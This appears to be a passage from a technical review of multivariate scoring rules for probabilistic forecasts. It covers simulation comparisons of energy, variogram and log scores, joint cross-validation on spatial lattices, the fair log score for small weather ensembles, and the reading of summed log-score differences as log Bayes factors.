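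Ziel and Berk repeated the experiment with pairs of standard normal values, using 512 observations and 16,384 draws from each forecast. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score changed by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by about 175%. But they argue that these percentages are a poor measure of whether a score can detect an error. For example, changing the units alters the percentage change in the log score but not the difference between two forecasts' log scores.

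They recommend the Diebold-Mariano statistic instead, which is the average score difference divided by its standard error. By this measure the energy score did almost as well as the Dawid-Sebastiani score. With a true correlation of zero, the statistic was about 4 or more for the following forecasts:

| Score | Negative forecast correlations | Positive forecast correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Sebastiani | −0.4 and below | 0.4 and above |
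| Energy | −0.5 and below | 0.4 and above |
| Variogram | −0.5 and below | 0.6 and above |

Ziel and Berk did not compute the log score, but the Dawid-Sebastiani score can be used in its place because the forecasts were normal. If the true correlation is zero and the forecast correlation is 0.4, the expected loss is 0.10 nats per observation, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.51 nats. The statistic is then about 4.6 with 512 observations but only 1.1 with the 30 that Marcotte and colleagues used, so the two studies are compatible. The energy score can detect a substantial error in one correlation with hundreds of observations, but it is a poor substitute for the log score with few observations and many variables.

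In a second experiment, Ziel and Berk set the true correlation to 0.71 and introduced errors in the mean, variance or correlation, each of which worsened the expected log score by 0.35 nats. With 256 observations, the average statistic ranged from about 5 to 9 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score and from about 3 to 8 for the energy score. The variogram score did about as well for errors in variance and correlation but did not detect errors in the mean.

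Their third experiment involved dependence that a covariance matrix does not fully describe. A household takes one shower each morning, at six, seven or eight o'clock, so its electricity use has exactly one peak, five standard deviations high. One wrong forecast gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a peak. Its marginal distributions are correct, but it has no peak on 30% of mornings. With 32 observations, the energy score distinguished the true model from this forecast and six others, while the Dawid-Sebastiani score did not always do so.

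The log score would detect the wrong dependence very well here. If the peaks are unmistakable, the true model assigns each possible pattern a probability of 1/3, and the wrong forecast assigns it 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27. The true model therefore scores log(9/4) ≈ 0.81 nats higher than the wrong forecast every morning, with almost no variation.

Alexander and colleagues defined the log score but tested only the energy score and variogram scores with three values of p. Their data were eight daily series each of commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from 1991 to 2018. They fitted eight models to the data, used each in turn to generate the true values for the next day, and checked how well the scores distinguished that model from the others. The variogram score with p = 0.5 did best overall, whereas Ziel and Berk had favoured the energy score. Which of these two scores does better evidently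 depends on the data and on how one measures success.

### A large gain for annual rainfall, and its cause

On real data nobody knows the true distribution, so a better score is harder to interpret. Fuglstad and colleagues compared two models for the logarithm of annual rainfall at 7,040 stations in the United States in 1981. The stationary model used the same covariance function everywhere. The non-stationary model let the variance, range and direction of strongest correlation change across the map, which required 513 parameters. They held out a random 20% of the stations, predicted their values from the rest, and repeated this 20 times.

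The non-stationary model had a better joint log score and a better average CRPS in all 20 splits. The log score improved a lot and the CRPS only slightly, while the error of the predicted values did not improve. Fuglstad and colleagues suggest that the models differed mainly in their joint distributions, which the CRPS at single stations does not measure. However, the two gains are hard to compare directly because the joint log score is a total over about 1,400 stations and the CRPS is an average per station.

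The authors did not believe the covariance structure that had scored so well. Rainfall rises sharply near 97° west, and elevation, the only explanatory variable, does not account for the rise. The model treated the wet east as a chance event in a field with a very long range and high variance. If that were true, overall rainfall in the east would change greatly from year to year, but other years' data show no such changes.

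They then took 15 years of data, removed the average pattern, and fitted both kinds of model again. The non-stationary model still scored better than the stationary one on the log score and the CRPS, but its predicted values were less accurate. In the west, its range had become so short that it made little use of neighbouring stations. The actual problem was that both models assumed a single standard deviation for the nugget, which was about 0.17 in the west and 0.08 in the east. The nugget here covers very local variation as well as measurement error.

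Giving the stationary model a separate nugget for each region took one extra parameter and improved the scores more than the non-stationary covariance had. A model with both features scored best, by a small margin. The joint log score had correctly indicated a fault in the original stationary model, but it did not identify the fault, and it was better for a complicated model that partly compensated for it.

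### Joint and pointwise cross-validation on a lattice

An evaluator who has the joint density can still choose to score each location separately. Cooper, Vehtari and Forbes (2025), in *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models*, examined how this choice affects model selection. They simulated data on a square lattice of 576 cells, mostly from a spatial autoregression, in which

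value in a cell = ρ × average of its neighbours + effect of covariates + noise.

The parameter ρ, which is not itself a correlation, runs from 0 for no dependence to just below 1. On a large lattice where each cell has four neighbours, the noise gives adjacent cells a correlation of about 0.28 when ρ is 0.5, 0.49 when ρ is 0.75, and 0.81 when ρ is 0.95.

For cross-validation, they left out square blocks one to eight cells wide, along with a one-cell border around each. They scored the predictions for each block both jointly and pointwise. The two scores are the same for a one-cell block.

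In the first experiment, each of two models lacked one covariate that affected the data. The better model lacked the one with the slightly weaker effect, 0.9 instead of 1. Cooper and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets for each of six values of ρ and counted how often cross-validation selected the better model. With ρ up to 0.5, block size and scoring method made little difference. With ρ at 0.75 or above, larger blocks led to fewer correct selections under pointwise scoring and moderately more under joint scoring.

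Correlation matters even when two models differ only in their means. Suppose the errors in two adjacent cells each have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of r. The models make the same prediction for the second cell, but their means for the first differ by 1, and one model is right. Under pointwise scoring, the right model leads by 0.5 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Joint scoring also uses the error in the second cell to predict the error in the first, which reduces the remaining standard deviation of the first error to √(1 − r²). The average lead rises to 0.5/(1 − r²), while the lead's standard deviation rises only to 1/√(1 − r²).

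For the average lead to be two standard errors above zero, pointwise scoring needs 16 independent pairs of cells and joint scoring needs 16(1 − r²). With the correlations for ρ = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, joint scoring needs about 15, 12 and 5 pairs. The difference is greater for larger blocks because most of their cells are far from the data used for fitting. The marginal forecasts for these cells are wide, but joint scoring can still use the other cells in the block.

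In the second experiment, the models disagreed about the dependence itself, and the threshold of 0.75 did not apply. One model counted only cells that share an edge as neighbours, which matched the simulated data, and the other also counted cells that touch at a corner. With ρ = 0, the data contain no information about neighbours, and both methods chose the correct model about half the time. At every higher value of ρ, joint scoring chose it more often than pointwise scoring in 500 simulated data sets. Pointwise scoring became sharply less accurate at ρ = 0.99. Cooper and colleagues found that joint scoring had the same advantage when the true model included corner neighbours, and when the models disagreed about whether dependence extends one step or two.

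A third experiment used the exponential covariance and a much smoother alternative, σ² exp(−d²/(2φ²)), with 1,200 data sets from each. Joint scoring again did better whenever a block contained more than one cell. Accuracy usually fell for both methods when the blocks were very large, because too little data remained for fitting. Across the experiments, a dozen to a few dozen blocks worked well compared with leaving out one cell at a time.

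### Vaccination in Australia and lung cancer in Pennsylvania

Cooper and colleagues then applied both methods to two sets of health data. The first gave the number of five-year-olds who were behind on their vaccinations in 1,156 areas of Australia in 2021. They compared all 105 pairs of 15 spatial models, using 12 blocks of neighbouring areas. Spatial dependence was strong, with an estimated ρ of 0.86. Joint scoring gave a larger score difference, relative to its estimated standard deviation, for all but a few of the pairs.

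The second data set covered lung cancer in the 67 counties of Pennsylvania in 2002. The estimated ρ was 0.58, and joint and pointwise scoring gave very similar results. No two models differed by more than 6 nats under either method.

These results fit the pattern from the simulations but are weaker evidence. For Australia and for Pennsylvania, the preferred model was the same under joint and pointwise scoring, so the scoring method did not affect either conclusion. The true model is also unknown, so a larger ratio does not show that a preference is correct. In Australia, each standard deviation was estimated from only 12 blocks.

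Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they compared spatial models only with each other, never with a model that treats locations as independent, and that they used only the log score. They consider their reliance on ρ perhaps the most significant limitation, because other spatial models measure dependence in ways that are not comparable, and some have no such parameter. An evaluator therefore cannot apply the threshold of 0.75 to every model. They suggest fitting a spatial autoregression to the data just to estimate ρ, whichever model the evaluator ends up preferring.

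They also chose the effects and noise levels in their simulations to make the better model moderately hard to identify, because the scoring method matters most in that range. Any reasonable method will find a model that is much better, and no method will find the better model if the data contain too little information.

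## How is the score computed from simulations, and how certain is a difference in scores?

Computing the joint log score requires the value of the predictive density at the observed map. For a normal forecast, this value can be calculated from a formula. For a Bayesian model, it is calculated as an average over simulated parameter values. A weather ensemble has only a few dozen maps, so the evaluator has to estimate the value from them. The error in that estimate adds to the uncertainty from having few observations.

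### Normal forecasts

For a normal forecast, the evaluator first factors the covariance matrix as Σ = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. L is the Cholesky factor of Σ. Solving Lz = y − m from the first row down gives a vector z, and the log score is

log p(y) = −0.919n − Σᵢ log Lᵢᵢ − ½ Σᵢ zᵢ².

The sum of log Lᵢᵢ is half the log determinant, and the sum of zᵢ² is the quadratic form. This is the chain rule in matrix form. Lᵢᵢ is the standard deviation of the i-th one-step forecast, and zᵢ is the error of that forecast in standard deviations.

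For the two neighbouring towns, L has 2 and 1.2 on its diagonal and 1.6 below it. The errors of 3 and 2 degrees give z₁ = 3/2 = 1.5 and z₂ = (2 − 1.6 × 1.5)/1.2 = −0.33. The score is −1.838 − 0.875 − 1.181 = −3.89, as before.

Adding logarithms also keeps the computer from rounding the determinant to zero. For the field with variance 1 and range 0.2 at 1,001 sites on a line, the determinant is about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

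The factorization takes about n³/6 multiplications and as many additions, and the matrix has n² entries. A laptop handles 1,000 sites in a fraction of a second. With 100,000 sites there are a million times as many multiplications, and the matrix fills 80 gigabytes. Modellers have several ways to reduce the cost:

- Vecchia's approximation keeps the chain rule but predicts each value from only a few nearby earlier ones, so the cost grows in proportion to n. For an exponential covariance on a line, one neighbour is enough to make it exact.
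- Low-rank methods describe the field with k underlying variables, where k is much smaller than n, at a cost of about nk².
- Sparse-precision methods work with the inverse of Σ and choose a model in which most of its entries are zero. On a map, the cost then grows roughly as n^1.5. Johannesson, Siegert and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Bayesian inference for analysis of spatio-temporal flood frequency data*, use this method for the spatial effects in a model of river floods at 554 British gauging stations.

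An approximation changes the forecast slightly, so an evaluator who compares an approximated model with an exact one is also scoring the approximation. The evaluator should check its effect by using a subset of sites small enough for the exact calculation.

### Averaging over posterior draws

A Bayesian fit usually produces a list of M simulated parameter values, θ₁ to θ_M, drawn from their distribution given the data (the posterior). The predictive density is the average of the densities for these draws, so its log score is approximately

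log [(1/M) Σᵢ p(y | θᵢ)].

The log score is computed by averaging the densities across draws and then taking the logarithm. If two draws give the observed map log densities of −100 and −110, their average density is e⁻¹⁰⁰(1 + e⁻¹⁰)/2, and its logarithm is −100.7. Averaging the logarithms instead gives −105. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the logarithms can never give the higher result. It scores the geometric mean of the densities, which has a total area below one unless all the draws agree, so −105 is not the log score of any forecast. Software subtracts the largest log density before exponentiating and adds it back after taking the logarithm, because computers round a number as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to zero.

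The alternative is to simulate outcomes from the model and estimate the density from them. A kernel density estimate places a narrow bump on each simulated outcome and averages the bumps. In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) compared the two methods for a single quantity whose true predictive distribution they knew. Under the log score, averaging the densities of 50 parameter draws was more accurate than a kernel estimate from 20,000 simulated outcomes. They found the same pattern in 74 quarterly forecasts of US economic growth, where the scores from averaged densities varied least between repeated simulation runs.

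Kernel estimates do badly mainly because the log score is very sensitive to the tails. They place a bump on each draw, and with 20,000 draws the standard rule gives each bump a standard deviation about 0.15 times that of the forecast. One forecast standard deviation beyond the most extreme draw, the estimated log density is 23 nats below the peak of that draw's bump, whatever the true tail looks like. Johannesson and colleagues used kernel estimates from 32,000 draws for most of their models, treated probabilities below 2⁻⁵⁰ as zero, and dropped the infinite scores that resulted. Dropping these scores removes the penalty where a forecast did worst. Their model has an explicit density once the parameters are known, so they could have averaged that density over draws of the parameters instead.

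### Why many sites make this harder

With many sites, even averaging densities can fail. The joint density is a product over the sites, so only the few draws that fit well at all of them contribute much to the average. In the example above, the better draw supplies 99.995% of the total.

Suppose that, under a model, the mean at each site is independently uncertain, with a standard deviation half that of the noise there. Estimating the joint density of a typical outcome to within 10%, or 0.1 nats in the log score, then takes about 550 draws for 10 sites and about 14 billion for 100. With far fewer draws, the estimate is usually too low because the sample misses the rare draws that would dominate the average. This error differs between models, so it can reverse their ranking.

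The evaluator can often avoid most of this by integrating exactly where possible. In the example, the variances of the noise and the uncertain mean add, so no draws are needed. In a spatial model with normal errors, the evaluator can usually treat the uncertain means the same way and average only over the few remaining parameters, such as the variance and range.

Kernel estimates deteriorate much sooner. If the sites are independent, 38% of simulated maps fall within half a standard deviation of the forecast mean at a single site, but only 0.007% do so at all of ten sites. That is about two maps in 32,000, and with 20 sites there would almost certainly be none. Wider kernels would include more maps but blur the forecast. Krüger and colleagues call this problem the "curse of dimensionality" for kernel estimates, and expect averaged densities to run into numerical difficulties in many dimensions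 too.

### Small weather ensembles

Running thousands of simulations would take a weather centre a lot of computing time, so the usual approach is to calculate the mean vector m and covariance matrix S of the ensemble members and score the normal density with those values. Using these estimates lowers the expected score, even if the members come from exactly the right distribution, because a small ensemble has, by chance, too little spread in some directions. An error in one of those directions produces a very large quadratic term.

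Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, calculate the bias exactly, extending a 2019 result by Siegert and colleagues for single quantities. With M members and n quantities, the quadratic term for the true mean and covariance enters the expected score multiplied by (M − 1)/(M − n − 2). They reverse this factor and remove the remaining bias, which does not depend on the true mean or covariance. The result is the fair log score:

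If the predictive density is Gaussian, an unbiased estimate of its logarithmic score at the observation y, computed from M independent simulations with sample mean m and sample covariance matrix S (with divisor M − 1), is −0.919n − ½ log det S − [(M − n − 2)/(2(M − 1))] (y − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − m) + ½ [Σᵢ ψ((M − i)/2) − n log((M − 1)/2) + n/M]. Here n is the dimension of y, ψ is the digamma function, the sum runs from i = 1 to n, and M must be greater than n + 2.

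The sum runs from i = 1 to n, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. If an ensemble of ten had exactly the mean and covariance in the example of the two towns, the correction would raise the score from −3.89 to −3.58.

The formula assumes that the members are independent draws from one multivariate normal distribution and that M is greater than n + 2. The observation may come from a different distribution. On average over ensembles, the fair score equals the score an infinitely large ensemble would receive.

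When the ensemble comes from the right distribution, the expected loss without the correction is about n(n + 3)/(4M) nats for large M. Doubling the number of sites therefore requires roughly four times as many members to keep this loss the same. For 12 quantities, the exact loss is 0.56 nats with 100 members and 38 nats with 16 members.

Leutbecher and Baran tested the correction on 91 forecasts from autumn 2023 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose ensemble has 100 members. They scored subsets of the members for 13 combinations of weather variables over the northern mid-latitudes. The table gives the amount in nats by which the 100-member forecast scored above the 16-member one:

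| Quantities forecast together | Day 2, uncorrected | Day 2, fair | Day 5, uncorrected | Day 5, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind at one level (2) | 0.34 | 0.009 | 0.30 | 0.034 |
| Temperature at four points (4) | 1.57 | 0.033 | 1.15 | 0.102 |
| Temperature at nine points (9) | 16.15 | 0.025 | 11.23 | 0.284 |
| Wind at six levels (12) | 68.83 | 0.202 | 55.09 | 0.663 |

Without the correction, a six-day temperature forecast with 100 members scored better than a two-day forecast with 12. For the 12 wind components, the gap of 69 nats is larger than the 37 that theory gives for a perfect ensemble. This is probably because the actual errors exceeded the ensemble's spread and the factor (M − 1)/(M − n − 2), which is 7.5 for 16 members, magnified the excess. The correction worked less well at longer lead times, when the forecasts were further from normal, but it still removed nearly nine tenths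 or more of the gap in every tabulated case for days 2 and 5.

The bias remains even when all the ensembles compared are the same size. Leutbecher and Baran simulated two quantities with a true correlation of 0.9. With small ensembles, the uncorrected score favoured forecasts whose correlation was too weak. According to their formula, this score is best at a correlation of about 0.79 for six members and 0.87 for twelve. The fair score was best at 0.9 even with six members.

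*Fair Box ordinate transform for forecasts following a multivariate Gaussian law* (Baran and Leutbecher, 2025) later applied the idea to a check of whether forecasts match the spread of the observations. It converts the quadratic term into a number that should be uniform between 0 and 1 if the forecast is right. With 50 members and 30 quantities, almost all the uncorrected values were near zero even for perfect forecasts, while the corrected values were uniform. *Fair logarithmic score for multivariate Gaussian forecasts* (Baran and Leutbecher, 2026), a conference abstract, restates the log score correction and its test without changing the formula.

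*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the fair version of the CRPS is no longer fair when the ensemble members are not independent draws from one distribution. The fair log score has the same weakness. The correction could therefore improve the score of a machine-learning method that adjusts each member in light of the others, even if its forecasts are no better.

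The fair score suits a developer who tests a model with 16 members and plans to run it with 100. Someone who will only receive 16 members should score the density they use, without correction. For a map of hundreds of sites, neither score can be computed from 50 members, because S then has no inverse. The evaluator must either fit a covariance function with a few parameters or score a few regional averages.

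### Rounded data and dry days

All of these methods treat the outcome as continuous, so with rounded data narrow spikes can inflate the score, as they did in the 2005 prediction contest mentioned earlier. Making every spike ten times narrower adds 2.3 nats per observation, or 2,300 nats over 1,000 observations, which is far more than any real difference in skill. The organisers' chapter, *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*, describes the contest as a test of whether machine-learning methods could give good probabilistic predictions instead of single values. *Lessons Learned in the Challenge* (Kohonen and Suomela, 2006) discusses the scoring problem from a competitor's side.

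This can happen unintentionally. If every value in a data set occurs at least twice, choosing the width of a kernel estimate by leave-one-out log score gives a width of zero.

The remedy is again to score a probability, this time the probability of the rounding interval. For a temperature reported as 23 degrees, the log probability under N(20, 2²) is −2.72, almost the same as the log density of −2.74, because the interval is narrow compared with the spread of the forecast. Under N(23, 0.1²) the log density is +1.38, but the log probability is practically zero, the highest possible score. With many sites, the interval becomes a box in n dimensions, and computing its probability usually requires simulation. A simpler approximation is to add the variance of the rounding error to the nugget. For temperatures rounded to whole degrees, this error has a standard deviation of about 0.29 degrees.

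Rainfall has a related problem, because zero has a positive probability and every other exact amount has probability zero. A suitable forecast gives a probability P₀ of no rain and a density f for the amount if it rains. Its score is log P₀ on a dry day and log[(1 − P₀) f(y)] on a day with rainfall y > 0. If P₀ is 0.7 and f is exponential with a mean of 5 mm, the forecast scores −0.36 on a dry day and −4.81 on a day with 10 mm of rain.

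This works only if all the forecasts treat zero in the same way. If a second forecast uses a continuous density of 0.5 per millimetre at zero, it scores −0.69 on a dry day, which is lower than the score of the forecast with P₀ = 0.7. In centimetres, the same density is 5 and its score is +1.61, which is higher. The ranking depends on the units because one score is the logarithm of a probability and the other is the logarithm of a density. Gneiting and Raftery acknowledge that a mixed density can handle rainfall, but they prefer scores such as the CRPS, which use cumulative probabilities and need no special treatment of zero.

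A forecast for a whole map must also describe which gauges are dry together. One common model treats rainfall as a normal field in which every value below a threshold counts as zero. The joint score is the log density at the wet gauges plus the log probability that all the other gauges are dry, given the amounts at the wet ones.

### Standard errors for score differences

Even when the scores are computed accurately, the evaluator must decide whether the better total reflects skill or luck. Lindgren recommends comparing the models outcome by outcome, which makes this much easier to judge. Suppose each model's daily score has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.95. The daily difference then has a standard deviation of 0.47 nats. Over 100 independent days, an average lead of 0.1 nats is 2.1 standard errors above zero. An evaluator who ignored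 the pairing would calculate a standard error of 0.21 nats and find no evidence of a difference.

Cooper, Vehtari and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov chain Monte Carlo*, use the same calculation for cross-validation. If the data are in K parts, D is the total of the K differences and s is their standard deviation, then the probability that the first model predicts better is approximately

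Φ(D / (s√K)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The approximation requires a reasonably large K, and it is poor if one or two extreme outcomes supply most of D.

More computing reduces the simulation error in each score, but not the uncertainty from limited data. Cooper and colleagues simulated 50 groups of five observations and compared the correct model with one that lacked a variable. After a few hundred simulation steps per chain, the simulation error was already much smaller than the uncertainty from limited data. Each joint density in this example covers only five observations, so the example does not show that short runs are enough for large maps.

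Both formulas treat the differences as independent, but neighbouring sites often favour the same model in the same year. If N differences have equal variances and an average correlation of r between pairs, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size.

Johannesson and colleagues applied such a correction in their study of annual peak river flows. They fitted their models to data up to 2000 and scored predictions for the following 13 years at 351 stations with long records, which gave about 4,500 score differences. The differences had little correlation from year to year, but they were correlated in space. From the distance over which this correlation extended, the researchers estimated that the stations were equivalent to only about 50 independent ones, giving an effective sample size of 13 × 50 = 650. By the formula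 above, an average correlation of just 0.017 between stations is enough to reduce 351 to 50.

The correction changes one of their conclusions. At stations with past records, their full spatial model beat separate fits to each station by an average of 0.03 nats, with a standard error of 0.02. The lead is about 1.3 standard errors when calculated from the unrounded values, so it doesn't settle which model is better. With 4,500 independent differences, the standard error would have been 2.6 times smaller, and the same lead would have looked decisive at about 3.5 standard errors. The full model's lead over a conventional regression on the characteristics of each river basin was 1.06 nats with a standard error of 0.04, which is clear with or without the correction. The total lead over the separate fits is more than 100 nats, which would be overwhelming evidence if it were read as a log Bayes factor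 and the double counting were ignored.

The figure of 50 is an estimate. A cruder method is to add up the differences across all stations within each year and calculate the standard error from the 13 yearly totals. This requires no estimate of spatial correlation, but 13 values give only a rough standard error.

A single map gives only one difference in joint scores, which is not enough to calculate a standard error. The evaluator can instead simulate maps from each model and see how much the difference varies. Suppose one forecast for the 100 sites in a line has correlations of 0.9ᵏ and another assumes independence. The first leads by an average of 82 nats if it is true, with a standard deviation of 20, and trails by an average of 340 if the second is true, with a standard deviation of 76. An observed lead of 60 nats for the first forecast would therefore be unremarkable if it were true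 and practically impossible if the second were. If neither model is true, the simulations do not show how much the difference would vary on another map.

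## Why is a difference in summed log scores a log Bayes factor?

An evaluator who finds one forecaster 3 nats ahead of another may want to know the probability that the leader's distribution is the right one. Bayes' rule gives this probability, and the data affect it only through the difference in log scores.

### From Bayes' rule to log scores

Suppose forecasters A and B each state a complete density for the data y in advance, with no parameters left to estimate. Let P(A) be the probability, before the data arrive, that A's density is the right one. By Bayes' rule, the probability afterwards is

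P(A | y) = P(A) p(y | A) / p(y),

where p(y) is the density of the data averaged over the forecasters. The formula for B has the same p(y), so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

P(A | y) / P(B | y) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [p(y | A) / p(y | B)].

A ratio of two probabilities like those on the left is called the odds. The last factor, which turns the prior odds into the posterior odds, is the Bayes factor for A against B. Taking logarithms gives

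log posterior odds = log prior odds + log p(y | A) − log p(y | B).

The last two terms are the difference between the forecasters' joint log scores. If both forecasters treat the cases in y as independent, each joint density is the product of the densities for the individual cases, so the difference in joint scores is the difference between the two sums of log scores.

Suppose A scores an average of 0.15 nats more than B over 20 independent cases. The total lead is 3 nats, so the Bayes factor is e³, or about 20. An evaluator who started with equal odds now has odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 0.95. One who started at 10 to 1 against A ends at about 2 to 1 in favour, a probability of 0.67. The strength of the evidence depends on the total lead, not the average, so the same average lead over 100 cases would give a total of 15 nats and a Bayes factor of about 3.3 million.

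Gneiting and Raftery point out that the identity holds for any probabilistic forecasting rule, not only for statistical models. They also suggest that differences in other proper scores could serve as a kind of predictive Bayes factor. Such differences can rank forecasters but do not convert into odds. For example, the CRPS for rainfall is in units of rainfall, so exponentiating a CRPS difference would give one answer in millimetres and another in inches.

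With several models M₁, …, M_K, let Sₖ be the total log score of model k. Its posterior probability is

P(Mₖ | y) = P(Mₖ) exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) exp(Sⱼ).

If three models have equal prior probabilities and total scores of −40, −43 and −44, their posterior probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding a fourth model that also scores −40 would reduce the first model's probability to 0.48, but the odds of the first model over the second would still be 20 to 1. The probabilities always add to one, even if all the models are poor.

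### The weight of evidence

Good called the log Bayes factor the weight of evidence. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the same phrase in 1878, but Good learned the idea from Alan Turing, as he recounts in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, when both were breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. Turing spoke of the "factor" in favour of a hypothesis. Good's later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, reports that Turing replied "I suppose so" when Good remarked that this was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem.

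Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper published after its declassification, explains the method with invented statistics about causes of death. One man in five dies of heart failure. We know three things about a dead man and want the odds that he was one of them:

| Evidence | Probability if heart failure | Probability if another cause | Factor | Weight in nats |
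|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 0.98 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 2.30 |
| All three | | | 64 | 4.16 |

The prior odds are 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are 64/4, or 16 to 1. Multiplying the factors requires the three facts to be independent both among men who died of heart failure and among men who died of other causes.

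The total is 18.1 decibans, the unit Turing used. A ban is a factor of 10 in the odds, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban, or 0.23 nats. I. J. Good thought a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive intuitively.

Good also justified using the logarithm. The weight of evidence should depend only on the probabilities of the evidence under the two hypotheses and, together with the prior probability, should determine the posterior probability. It must therefore be a function of the Bayes factor, and if successive weights are also to add up, it must be a logarithm of the Bayes factor. Good criticized measuring support by the rise in a hypothesis's probability. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 would then count the same as a rise from 0.75 to 1, although the first requires 1.1 nats of evidence and the second an infinite amount.

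Lavine and Schervish (1999) objected that a Bayes factor measures a change in the odds on a hypothesis rather than how well supported the hypothesis is, as Mattei (2019) reports in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*. For example, if the prior odds on a hypothesis are 1 to 1,000, a Bayes factor of 20 in its favor still leaves odds of 50 to 1 against it.

Turing also found that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative, which is the propriety of the log score in another form, and that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by (2/3)/(5/6) = 0.8. If the die is fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 1, but the average logarithm is −0.07 nats.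 After 100 throws of a fair die, the factor is typically about 0.001, but its average is still 1 because a few unusual runs produce very large factors.

If the weight of evidence for the true hypothesis has a normal distribution, its variance in nats is twice its mean. A lead with an expected value of 3 nats therefore has a standard deviation of 2.4. The lead is below 0.6 nats (a Bayes factor of less than 2) about one time in six, and above 5.4 nats (a factor of more than 200) equally often. The wrong forecaster has the higher summed log score 11% of the time.

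### Models with unknown parameters

Most statistical models have parameters θ that the modeller must estimate. Such a model M gives the whole data set the density

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ,

where p(θ | M) is the prior distribution of the parameters. This is the marginal likelihood, or integrated likelihood. The Bayes factor between two such models is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods.

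By the chain rule, the log marginal likelihood is a sum of one-step-ahead log scores:

log p(y | M) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, M).

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, based what he called the prequential approach, short for "predictive sequential", on this interpretation. Each term scores a model's forecast of one observation given only the earlier ones, so the first forecast uses only the prior.

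Suppose it rains on eight days out of ten. A fixed model gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day. A learning model assumes that the probability is constant but unknown, and its prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r rainy days out of t, the learning model's probability of rain on the next day is (r + 1)/(t + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. The fixed model's total log score is −6.93. The learning model's total depends on which days it may learn from:

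| Basis of the learning model's forecast for each day | Total log score | Lead over the fixed model | Lead as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior alone | −6.93 | 0 | 1 |
| The earlier days | −6.20 | 0.73 | 2.07 |
| The other nine days | −5.96 | 0.97 | 2.65 |
| All ten days, using the best-fitting probability of 0.8 | −5.00 | 1.93 | 6.87 |

Only the forecasts from earlier days give the Bayes factor, 2.07. Forecasts from the prior alone leave out everything the model learns during the ten days. Forecasts that use all ten days have already used the outcome they are predicting. Forecasts from the other nine days, as in leave-one-out cross-validation, avoid this, but any two days' outcomes then help to predict each other. *Prequential Analysis*, a summary of the approach, calls this "indirect substitution bias". One-step-ahead forecasts avoid it because each outcome helps to predict only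 later ones.

### The score on held-out data

The same decomposition works for blocks of data. If a model learns from y_old and then predicts y_new, the definition of a conditional density gives

log p(y_new | y_old, M) = log p(y_old, y_new | M) − log p(y_old | M).

The joint log score on the held-out data is therefore a difference of two log marginal likelihoods. The difference in this score between two models is the log Bayes factor for the held-out data, conditional on the training data.

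Suppose it rains on four of the next five days. The learning model's log marginal likelihood is −8.89 for all fifteen days and −6.20 for the first ten, so its held-out score for the last five is −2.69. The fixed model scores −3.47 on the same five days. The learning model's score is 0.78 nats higher, which is a Bayes factor of 2.18 in its favor.

This factor of 2.18 multiplies the odds the evaluator holds after the tenth day. An evaluator who starts with equal odds reaches 2.07 to 1 by then and ends at about 4.5 to 1. Applying the factor to equal odds instead would discard the first ten days' evidence about the models. Some evaluators do this because the earliest forecasts depend heavily on the prior.

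The held-out score must also be joint. If we score each of the five days separately, using only the first ten days to predict it, the learning model's total is −2.54 and its lead corresponds to a factor of 2.53 instead of 2.18. The five days are dependent under the learning model because each rainy day raises its estimate of the probability of rain. In a spatial model, the values at held-out sites also depend on each other, often much more strongly.

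### The link to BIC

Computing a marginal likelihood can be difficult, so many modellers use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978. On the scale of the log score it is

log p(y | θ̂, M) − (d/2) log n,

where θ̂ is the best-fitting parameter value, d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Software often reports this quantity multiplied by −2. For the learning model after ten days, it is −5.00 − 1.15 = −6.16, close to the exact value of −6.20.

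The penalty accumulates through the one-step-ahead scores. In a regular model that fits the data-generating process, the error in one estimated parameter after t observations lowers the log score of the next forecast by about 1/(2t) nats on average. Summing these reductions over n observations gives roughly ½ log n per parameter.

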